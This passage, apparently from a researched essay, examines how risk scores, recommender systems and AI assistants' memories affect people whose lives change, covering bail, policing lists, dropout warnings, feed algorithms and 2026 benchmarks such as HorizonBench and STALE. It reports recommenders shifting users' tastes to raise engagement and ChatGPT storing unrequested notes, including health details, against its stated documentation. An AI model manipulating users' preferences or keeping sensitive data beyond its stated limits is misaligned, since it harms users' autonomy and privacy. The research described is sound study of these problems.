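None of these studies involved a risk score, but they matter for scores because most tools use past convictions as an input. If the Texas estimates are right, much of the higher risk associated with a first felony conviction is caused by the conviction itself rather than by prior differences in the people convicted.

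### Detention before trial

A risk score can lead to detention, since American judges use tools like the PSA when they decide whom to release. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied courts that assign defendants to bail judges almost at random. If one judge detains 50 of every 100 defendants and another detains 30, and the defendants are otherwise alike, any later difference between the groups should come from the 20 extra detentions.

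Detained defendants were more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. In the final version of the study, which used records from Philadelphia and Miami, the increase was about 14 percentage points. Detention also seemed to reduce later formal employment. Before trial, it prevented some offences and missed hearings, but it had no detectable effect on future crime.

This is some evidence against the idea that locking people up turns them into criminals, though time in jail before trial is usually much shorter than the five years Terrell served in the invented case. An indirect effect, through convictions, could also be too small to notice. If detention leads to 14 more convictions per 100 defendants, and each raises the chance of reoffending by 30 percentage points as in Texas, about four more people per 100 will reoffend over ten years (14 × 0.3). The true figure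 is probably lower, because many defendants already have a felony record, and people with one seemed to gain little in Texas from avoiding another conviction.

### More arrests, but perhaps not more shootings

In March 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on a "Strategic Subjects List" because a model rated them as likely to be killed. For each person, the model counted the homicide victims who had been arrested with them and, separately, those who had been arrested with one of their associates. The model predicted who would be a victim, but the police treated the people on the list as "persons of interest".

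Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared these people with a matched group who had similar scores and records but were not on the list. The comparison was possible because each district listed its own highest scorers and headquarters also had some discretion, so people with the same score could be on the list or off it. Over the next year, being on the list made no clear difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. But people on the list were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that estimate is based on only nine arrests among them and five in the matched group.

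Police attention is a more likely explanation than the list making people more violent. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects, which could lead to more arrests even if the number of shootings stayed the same.

The date of the shooting was known for only five of the nine arrests. One of those five shootings happened before the list existed, so the list can't have caused it. Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the list had backfired, but they couldn't rule it out.

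People on the list got little help. Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use it, and mostly told officers to contact the people named. People on the list had more recorded contact with the police than the comparison group, but this didn't explain their extra arrests for shootings. In more than two thirds of the presentations that the researchers watched at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. The results are therefore little evidence of what would happen if a high score led to a serious offer of support.

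Chicago's police objected to the evaluation, as Fox News' *Chicago police push back on criticism of crime prediction system* reported. The model had improved since the pilot, and by 2015 its developers said 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest had been involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure counts people arrested for shootings, using the list to find suspects would make the model look more accurate.

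### Warnings that changed little

School dropout warnings are meant to prevent the dropouts they predict. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues tested this in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system they studied used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time, then labelled the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The labels sorted pupils fairly well. Almost 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

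The researchers estimated the labels' effects by comparing pupils just above and just below each cut-off. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2 points or so (−3 to 7).

This study isolates the effect of a computer's prediction better than the one in Chicago, and it found no sign that the label made pupils drop out. For pupils near the cut-offs, a harmful effect of more than two or three points is unlikely. But the estimate combines the effects of the label and of schools' response to it, so extra help from staff could have hidden a discouraging effect on pupils.

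The schools may not have done much with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never prescribed how schools should act on them and did not systematically record what schools did. Other warning systems have had similarly modest results. A trial cited by Perdomo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt one. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in the adopting schools were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed.

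The Wisconsin scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time, and a five-point effect from the warnings is too small to explain that 45-point gap. Non-white pupils who were just as likely to graduate had scores of about 60%, so a school that worked through its list from the lowest score upwards would have reached them later.

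Some former pupils objected to the labels. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, credited the people around her who gave her a second chance. She felt that labelling children denied them that chance. Graduation rates can't show whether she is right that the label is unfair, just as Ray's reoffending couldn't show whether the parole board had treated him with respect.

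Perdomo and colleagues suggest a way to avoid labelling individuals. They found that information about schools and districts was enough to identify a group of pupils at least as suitable for help as those with the worst individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Extra money for those schools would reach many pupils who need help without telling teachers that any particular child was likely to fail.

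In 2005 the psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations, including the primary school experiment described earlier. They concluded that expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. Self-fulfilling effects are usually small and tend to fade over the years. But Jussim and Harber noted that the effects may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups, so the average may be a poor guide to people with criminal records. An employer who rejects Dana because of her burglary also never finds out how well she would have worked, whereas a teacher sees a pupil every day and can correct a bad guess.

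### Teaching adolescents that people can change

In a trial published in 2013, the psychologist David Yeager and his colleagues tested whether teaching teenagers that people can change would affect how they behave. Of 230 pupils aged 14 to 16, some attended six sessions on this idea, others learned coping skills, and the rest had no extra lessons. A month later, the pupils played a computer ball game in which other players left them out, and then chose how much hot sauce one of those players would have to eat. Pupils who had learned that people can change retaliated less than those in the other two groups. They also had fewer conduct problems at school three months after the lessons.

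In 2022, Jessica Schleider and colleagues reported a larger trial on depression, in which 2,452 American adolescents each completed a single online session. A session on people's capacity to change slightly reduced depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a session that only encouraged participants to share their feelings. But a session about doing enjoyable activities worked about as well. The trial supports the general approach, but it didn't test whether the effect on aggression would replicate.

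These trials are only indirectly relevant to risk scores, because nobody had given the pupils an official label. The 2013 result may be more relevant to people who use scores than to people who receive them, because the pupils became less harsh towards someone who had just treated them badly. Nobody has tested whether the same lesson would change how employers or probation officers treat someone like Dana.

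### How to isolate the effect of a score

The studies of Florida, Texas and Virginia are about convictions, and the study of bail is about detention. The label came from a model only in Chicago and Wisconsin, where it could also affect what officials did. The 2025 trial of mental health outreach in Kansas tested the help that followed a forecast, not the effect of the forecast.

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether the judge saw a defendant's PSA risk scores before deciding on release. Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied about 1,900 cases and reported in 2023 that seeing the scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. If officials mostly ignore a score, it can't do much harm through their decisions. But this was one county, and judges elsewhere may rely on scores more.

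A fuller experiment could take place in a probation service. Researchers would calculate everyone's score and then randomly assign people to three groups.

| Group | Officer sees the score | Supervision depends on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |

Officers would meet people in the first two groups equally often and under the same rules. If people with high scores reoffended more in group 2 than in group 1, the cause would have to be something subtler than the amount of supervision, such as a colder manner or a lack of encouragement. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show what the treatment added. The researchers could also tell a randomly chosen half of each group their scores, to see whether knowing them affects behaviour.

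Closer watching would still be a problem, because an officer who has seen a high score may look harder for breaches. The researchers would need a measure of offending that doesn't depend on officials, such as confidential interviews. They should also withhold the scores from the police.

The experiment would need about 1,100 people with high scores in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reoffending from 20% to 25%. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 in each group, and detecting a rise to 21% would take more than 25,000. The Dane County trial had about 950 cases in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

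Withholding scores might put the public at risk if officers would have used them to prevent crimes. Running the experiment when a service introduces a new tool would weaken this objection. Few services can train every office at once, so some offices would have to wait anyway, and the service could choose the order by lottery.

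## Whether recommender systems hold people to earlier tastes

The officials who see Dana's risk score may ignore it, but a recommender acts on its profile of her directly, many times a day, and then learns from what she does next. This makes it easier for a wrong profile to persist, though each mistake usually harms her much less than a mistaken risk score would.

### How a new interest stays hidden

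The system uses Dana's past behaviour to predict which items she will choose, and shows her those. Her choices among them become new training data. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, point out that one can describe this loop as Dana steering the system through her clicks or as the system steering her through what it shows.

In the month when Dana stops drinking and begins to train as an electrician, the platform has already shown her 100 cocktail videos, and she has clicked on 50. It has never shown her a wiring video, so it estimates her click rate for those at 5%, the rate among viewers with similar histories. In fact, she would now click on 60% of wiring videos and only 10% of cocktail videos. Each week the platform shows her 100 videos from whichever topic has the higher estimate.

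| | Estimate for cocktails | Estimate for wiring |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 5% |
| After 1 week | 30% | 5% |
| After 2 weeks | 23% | 5% |
| After 10 weeks | 14% | 5% |

The estimate for cocktails keeps falling towards 10% but never reaches 5%, so the platform never recommends wiring. It learns that Dana is losing interest in cocktails, but not what she would like instead. Its model is performatively stable, in the sense used earlier.

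The platform loses too, since it gets ten clicks a week when it could have had 60, so it has a commercial reason to experiment. If it gave wiring five of the 100 places, and gave its 5% guess the weight of one click in 20 showings, wiring would overtake cocktails in the third week. But the platform doesn't know to try wiring. If there were a thousand untried topics and it filled the five places at random, a wiring video would come up about once in four years.

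Real systems narrow the choice in several stages. Greene and Shmueli (2019), in *How Personal Is Machine Learning Personalization?*, describe how Instagram's Explore page worked at the time. The software found accounts similar to those a user had visited and sampled 500 of their posts. It cut these to 150, then to 50, and ranked 25 by how likely the user was to like them, save them or otherwise engage with them. A further rule added some variety. Posts about an interest the user had never shown could appear only if they were among the first 500, because the later stages could only discard and reorder posts.

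Dana can also get around the loop by searching for wiring videos, or a friend can send her one. The loop is therefore most confining for interests that people wouldn't think to search for. Feeds may also be less personal than people assume. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) cites a study in which only about 30% to 50% of the videos in TikTok feeds reflected the user's own interests and behaviour, though it warns that findings about TikTok go out of date quickly.

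### Models of changing taste

Engineers have known for a long time that tastes drift. Koren (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, worked with more than 100 million dated film ratings that Netflix had released for a prize contest. His model multiplies a user's vector by a film's vector, as in the cocktail example, but each entry in the user's vector can vary with the date *t*:

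entry(*t*) = stable part + α × dev(*t*) + part for that day only.

dev(*t*) measures how far the date is from the middle of the user's rating history and is negative for earlier dates. It grows more slowly than the gap, so doubling the gap adds only about a third to the drift. The model learns a separate α for each user and entry, and the last term captures passing moods. A version with ten entries per vector predicted ratings better than a plain model with 200.

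Koren also tried the simpler remedy of giving old ratings less weight, but predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight. Many old preferences persist, and old ratings also help identify which films appeal to the same people.

His model tracked past changes mainly to separate lasting tastes from temporary ones, and it did not forecast how a user would change next. It also could not have discovered a taste that was absent from the data. Suppose Dana has watched only cocktail videos, each with the vector (1, 0), and her own vector is (*a*, *b*), where *b* is her interest in wiring. Her predicted response to every video she has seen is 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*, which equals *a*, so changing *b* does not affect these predictions. Training also penalises large entries, to avoid overfitting to a few ratings, and the penalty on *b* is smallest when *b* is zero. Even if *b* can vary over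 time, the best fit is zero on every date.

Real entries mix many topics, so a new taste can sometimes show up indirectly. If other people who lost interest in cocktails went on to watch wiring videos, the model might try recommending those videos to Dana. This works best for people whose tastes change in common ways.

### What a user could bring into view

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, ask whether a user could get a particular item recommended by any means open to her. An item is reachable for Dana if some change that she is able to make to her ratings would bring it into her recommendations. The effort required is the solution to this problem:

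minimise cost(**r**; **r**₀), subject to the system recommending the item to someone with ratings **r**,

where **r**₀ is her present set of ratings and the cost measures how far she has to depart from them. If no permitted set of ratings would do it, the item is out of her reach.

Some items may be out of reach for everybody. One example is a video about wiring a cocktail bar, with the vector (0.5, 0.5). If a viewer's profile is (*a*, *b*), cocktail videos score *a*, wiring videos score *b*, and this video scores (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2. The average of two numbers can't be higher than both of them, so a platform that shows only its top choice will never pick this video while the others are available, whatever the viewer does.

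Dean and colleagues tested models trained on ratings of 10,681 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Only about 60% of the films were reachable by anyone who had rated fewer than 100 when the models used 16 entries per vector, compared with about 99% when they used 256 or more. The test can miss some reachable films, so the true figures may be higher. Films that failed the test tended to be less popular.

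A larger model makes more films reachable, but users may have to change more ratings to reach them. In the simplest case, where the system shows one item at a time, a user who can change 16 sufficiently varied ratings can reach everything available in a 16-entry model. With 512 entries, the same guarantee requires 512 such ratings.

How many films users could reach also depended on which ratings they could change. When the simulation let them change old ratings, users with long histories could reach more films. When users could only react to five new suggestions, a long history slightly reduced what they could reach, because the old ratings kept their profiles from changing much. Users could also reach slightly more films when the five suggestions were random than when they were the system's best guesses. These results support letting people edit their history, but they cover only one round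 of recommendations and don't show that users would make the effort.

Rakova and Chowdhury propose a measure called "barrier-to-exit", which estimates how much a user must do before a system registers a change in their preferences. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The study used about 50,000 very active raters whose ratings in some category had swung from unusually high to unusually low. After adjusting for how much people rated, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the period.

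The trend is weak evidence that Amazon made it harder for people's tastes to change. The data contain ratings but no recommendations, so a shift in how people review books could produce the same trend. Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no "smoking gun".

### Recommenders that change people

A recommender system can also make users more predictable by changing their tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain the incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them click more reliably. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement gets more of it by moving users towards those tastes, even if none of its designers intended this.

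The effect appeared in a simulation where all users began with similar tastes and behaved more predictably in some regions of taste than in others. A system trained on long-run engagement shifted their tastes strongly into one region. A system that considered only the next choice shifted them in the same direction, but less.

To judge whether a shift in users' tastes was suspect, the researchers compared it with a "natural" shift, meaning how the same users' tastes would have changed under random recommendations. They then trained a new system to do well by three standards at once. The table shows each system's engagement by each standard.

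| Tastes used as the standard | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The restrained system got about 30% less engagement, and its recommendations would have suited its users' earlier tastes. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Original tastes are also an awkward standard for someone like Dana, because a system that relied on them alone would treat her loss of interest in cocktails as damage to avoid. Carroll and colleagues warn against trying to keep people's preferences static.

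The best field evidence is about politics. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and three colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. *Nature* published the results in 2026. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. In a set of reading notes, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Giglietto adds that the switch didn't affect which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

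Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, as people who moved to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in their views. The likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person follows. As Giglietto explains, those activists' posts kept filling the feed afterwards.

This also casts doubt on an earlier reassuring result. In a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 election, turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University, where Gauthier works. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that such studies couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before it was turned off.

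Gauthier and his colleagues turned the algorithm on for people who were new to it and off for different people who had already been using it, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The views of those who lost the algorithm might also have drifted back after more than seven weeks without it. The experiment shows that turning off an algorithm doesn't quickly undo its effects, but it doesn't show that the effects are permanent.

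### Which self to serve

If a recommender can change what people want, the goal of giving people what they want no longer determines what it should recommend. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work through the options in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using an invented user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos but would love them after seeing one. The first video is worth −100 by his present tastes, and each further one is worth 100 by his later tastes.

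Suppose a platform scores each video by how Bob feels when he sees it, adds up the scores, and counts leaving him alone as zero. If he dislikes the first video (−100) but likes the next two (+100 each), the total is 100, so by this measure the platform should convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-run engagement implicitly do this sum.

Judging every video by Bob's original tastes would protect him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy enthusiast and later lost interest, the same rule would have the platform try to win him back. This is called "reward lock-in", and much the same would happen to Dana if a platform kept making recommendations for the person she was when she worked behind a bar. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because a person whose tastes it has kept the same will keep asking for the same things. Judging by Bob's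 final tastes is no better, because the platform could then do anything to him as long as he ended up pleased.

They compared eight rules of this kind and found faults in all of them. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every self the person might become would be at least as well off, by that self's own standards, as without the system. Nobody could object to the result, but in Bob's case the rule would stop the platform from doing anything. A feed can't really do nothing, because it has to put something at the top.

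They remain hopeful because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which self counts. Friends notice, for example, how a wish was expressed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on research in psychology and economics to describe preferences as layered, with momentary wants at the surface and practical goals, commitments about identity and broad values underneath. Dana reveals a momentary want when she clicks on a cocktail video at midnight, but a commitment when she asks the platform to hide alcohol.

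The platform receives thousands of clicks for every deliberate request, so a system that gives them equal weight will mostly follow the clicks. Giving requests more weight wouldn't hold Dana to her earlier tastes permanently, since she could withdraw a request as deliberately as she made it. In case she withdraws it on a bad night, the platform could ask her to confirm the next day.

### Trying to leave old content behind

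For some people, an outdated profile is painful as well as annoying. In 2019 Anthony Pinter and colleagues published interviews with people who came across upsetting content about former partners on Facebook. Unfriending or blocking the ex often wasn't enough, because reminders also came through mutual friends and the ex's relatives. Rakova and Chowdhury cite a survey of 283 transgender people who had transitioned while using Facebook. It identified the kinds of data that caused trouble when they tried to separate themselves from a past identity.

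The journalist Gillian Brockell described a crueller case in 2018, in an open letter to technology companies after her son was stillborn. Their systems had detected her pregnancy and kept showing her advertisements for baby products. When she marked these as not relevant, she was shown advertisements for nursing bras, apparently because the systems had inferred that she had given birth. A model that predicts what will happen to a person from what usually happens will fail people who experience something less common.

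These accounts show why it matters whether the controls work, but they come from people who were hurt, so they can't show how often this happens. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel", the most effective control, prevented 43%.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test on TikTok, using automated accounts on simulated phones. The researchers first established an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by having each account watch every video on that topic among 200 in its feed. They then copied the account's history onto several new accounts, so that they could vary the behavior of otherwise identical users. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped videos on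 the topic, while others watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested".

Skipping videos and pressing the button both reduced the topic's share of the feed. The button usually worked better, even though the accounts that pressed it had just watched the video. But TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

In a final round of 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic, and it often came to dominate their feeds again, which Kaplan and colleagues call a relapse. This is useful to someone who has started cooking again, but if someone is trying to give up gambling, a short lapse could undo the effect of all their button presses. Relapse was less common for sports betting than for the other two topics, which is mildly reassuring. These accounts had histories of only a few hundred videos, though, so the test can't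 show how well the button works after years of viewing.

TikTok also lets users refresh the whole feed, which this experiment didn't test. A refresh would remove Dana's wiring videos along with the cocktail ones. On X, clearing her inferred tastes but keeping the list of accounts she follows might change little.

Regulators mostly require platforms to offer controls, and set fewer rules about how well those controls work. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of that version, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled feed. China's rules, in force since March 2022, require services to let users switch off personalised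 recommendations and delete the tags that describe them. In its code on protecting children, the British regulator Ofcom tells large platforms that pose enough risk to let children give negative feedback on recommendations, and to act on it.

### The case for continuity

One might object that testing for changed tastes serves only a minority of users. Most people who liked crime dramas last year still like them, and they would be irritated by a feed that kept checking whether their tastes had changed. Koren's finding that old ratings deserve full weight supports this objection. Each experimental recommendation also displaces something the user would probably enjoy.

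The objection is a good reason not to make every feed discount older data quickly. If five users in 100 change their tastes sharply in a year, discounting quickly helps those five and makes recommendations worse for many of the other 95. But an average across all users is a poor measure of how well a system serves the five, because errors in their recommendations barely affect it. The Netflix test also scored predictions only for films that people later rated, so it couldn't account for films that someone would have loved but never came across.

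A recommender system can preserve continuity and still be easy to correct. Software can't easily distinguish a lasting change in taste from a passing one, but the user often can. A platform could keep using people's long-term history by default and let them remove a single topic. The control would be easy to find and stay in force until they cancelled it, and people who never used it would lose nothing.

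People who want continuity may not want their recommendations to keep matching their past clicks. Dana, for example, decided five years ago to stop drinking and has kept to that decision. A feed that dropped cocktail videos would fit that decision better than one that kept recommending them because of her viewing history.

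## Whether AI assistants notice that a user has changed

A recommender has to infer Dana's decisions from her clicks, but she can tell an AI assistant about them in a sentence. That should make it easier for assistants to keep up when someone changes. But people often mention a change while asking about something else, and tests from 2026 show that assistants frequently respond as if nothing had changed.

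### Who writes the notes

Users ask for very few of the notes that assistants keep about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had used their data protection rights to obtain their records and then donated them. The researchers looked for requests by searching the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, so ChatGPT appears to have created the other 96% unasked. The search would have missed requests phrased in other ways, but it would need to have missed more than 900 for users to have requested even half the entries.

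What the user had said directly supported 84% of the notes. About half the notes contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. OpenAI's documentation, as Dash and colleagues summarise it, rules out storing short-lived facts. It also rules out storing sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet 35% of the users had health information in their ChatGPT memory.

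### A test built around life events

Real conversations are a poor test of whether an assistant notices that a user's preferences have changed, because nobody records when the changes happened. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses invented users. Software first sets each user's preferences and when they change, and language models then write six months of conversations to match. Each change follows a life event, which the user mentions in one conversation without stating the new preference. Later conversations sometimes reveal that preference.

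One invented user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she enjoys comforting replies full of stories and images. Over the autumn her restaurant burns down, she wins a heritage award, and she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a jolt of confidence. The model being tested must choose among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones is a story, which matches a preference she no longer holds.

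The full test has 4,245 questions about 360 invented users, and 59% of the questions concern preferences that have changed. Li and colleagues tried it on 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten scored below the 20% that random guessing would give. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the user's old preference, and every model exceeded the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

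These differences are small. Most wrong answers did not match the user's old preference, and the models also did badly on preferences that had never changed. The tendency to choose the old preference also varied with which of three models had written the questions. On questions written by OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets, which is about what evenly spread errors would produce. So the main results are good evidence that models struggle to work out what a long-term user wants, but weaker evidence that they favour old preferences.

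### Why the scores are so low

The raw scores look worse than they are because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each question to five models without the user's history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording of the replies alone. They kept only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates. If the models had guessed at random, all five would have been wrong on 33% of questions (0.8⁵), so they evidently did better than chance without the history.

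Suppose most models would pick the same one of a question's five replies, whoever the user was. If that reply is correct, the filter removes the question. In most of the remaining questions, the reply that models tend to pick is wrong, so a model that ignored the history and picked it would score close to zero, not the 20% expected from random guessing. When the researchers also included questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

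Comparisons within the test are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. The most useful one used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on a sample of 200 questions. The researchers first cut each history down to the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

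| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing months of irrelevant conversation didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, which means both models had often failed to infer it from the event.

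Gemini 4 Argon chose correctly on 51% of the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence of a change, compared with 20% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also got half the questions wrong even when the user had stated the change, so inferring changes can't be its only difficulty. Some of the questions may be flawed, since the two models correctly named the preference that a single reply was written to express only about 82% of the time.

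People can usually infer how a life event has changed a user's preference. For 60 of the questions, three annotators read what the user said about the event, saw the old preference, and picked the likely new one from five options. The majority chose the intended answer 87% of the time. But their task was easier, because the researchers had told them which preference to think about.

### How often life events change real preferences

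The software sets when the invented users' preferences change. To make these changes realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people about every two weeks for 13 weeks. In each survey, people described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, from one to seven, six of their preferences that it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey.

The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This percentage depends heavily on the size of the shift required.

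| Smallest shift that counts | Events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these shifts may not be due to the event, since people's ratings also vary with mood and carelessness. The estimate leaves out planned events that fell through, which could have shown how much ratings change without an event. The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

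Even taken at face value, the study gives reason not to assume too much change. In the events that counted, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved, so any one linked preference showed a large shift of this kind after only about 8% of events (0.175 × 2.6 ÷ 6). An assistant that discarded an old preference whenever a related event came up would usually be wrong. The benchmark rewards assuming change more often, because most of its questions concern preferences that did change. When a real user mentions a life event, it is usually better to ask whether a preference has changed than to assume either way.

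### Why search misses the life event

Assistants often can't reread everything a user has written, so they search for the parts that resemble the new message. Suppose Dana tells her assistant in March that she likes going to the gym on weekday evenings. In September, while asking for help with an invoice, she mentions that she has started taking emergency call-outs in the evenings. In October she asks for a fitness plan. A search for text similar to "fitness plan" will find the note about the gym but probably not the conversation about the invoice, which contains the only sign that the note is out of date.

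Li and colleagues' software had recorded which conversation contained each life event, so they could check whether a search found the right one. A keyword search that returned the ten best-matching turns found it for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. Models answered no more accurately with searches based on meaning than with the keyword search. All five models in this experiment were less accurate with every search method than when they read the full history. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, for instance, fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%.

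Having a model take notes as conversations arrive, when the life event is still in front of it, did not solve this problem for the two models tested. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to write notes from the relevant conversations, recording any preference that had changed and why. When the models answered from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42%, lower than when they read the conversations directly. A model that misses a change can't write it down, and its notes may also leave out the details that would have revealed the change later.

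### Recognising a change without acting on it

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *STALE* separated noticing a change from acting on it. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions having broken a leg. The researchers then ask the assistant directly whether the user still cycles to work, ask for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and ask for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bike or the leg.

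The benchmark has 400 such scenarios. In half, the old and new remarks concern the same thing, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of life affects another, as with the leg and the commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine ordinary models tested.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same subject | Knock-on effect |
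|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the old fact is out of date | 92% | 69% |
| Rejects a question that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Acts on the change unprompted | 71% | 55% |

When asked, a model may correctly answer that the user no longer cycles, yet still recommend cycling. This gap was wider for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, which identified 76% of the same-subject changes but acted on only 39%.

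The low scores for rejecting a false assumption are harder to interpret. If Dana says "since I cycle every day", her message is newer than the one about the broken leg, and the leg may have healed. Accepting what she says could be more sensible than correcting her. The benchmark also counts some bold inferences as correct. In one case, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be on holiday.

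Adding a separate memory system often didn't help. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested. Its searches found the new information in 78% of cases where the question concerned the old fact directly, but the final answers were often still wrong. The problem began earlier, when LightMem received the new information. It retrieved the matching old note 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. The memory then contained both old and new notes, with nothing to show which was current.

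Models can miss a change even when the user has stated it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says that visual materials suit them best, later says that they prefer reading, and later still mentions that "visual" was an earlier choice that no longer applies. When asked for the user's current preference, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answers "visual".

The model hasn't lost the new preference. When it gave an old answer, the researchers could still read the current one from its internal activity with a simple classifier, which gave the correct value an average probability of 85%. The problem lies in attention, the process by which a language model weights earlier parts of the text when producing an answer. In a simplified version of their model, suppose there are *k* old values with equal attention scores, and the current value's score is higher by *d*.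 The chance that the model copies the current value is then

eᵈ ÷ (eᵈ + k).

When *d* = 1, the chance is 73% with one old value but only 40% with four. The current value still gets more attention than any single old value, but the four old values together get more. People who have changed their minds several times are therefore the most likely to get an outdated answer.

Larger models handle simple updates much better. GPT-5 answered correctly on all 36 prompts in which a value had changed 256 times. But on warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in only 9 of 40 cases, though it answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of that state. The researchers also found that mentioning an old value close to the question, even marked as past, raised the small Qwen model's rate of old answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o made no such errors in that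 test. With a weak model, then, Dana may do better to say "I train in the mornings" than "I no longer train in the evenings".

### Notes that override the user

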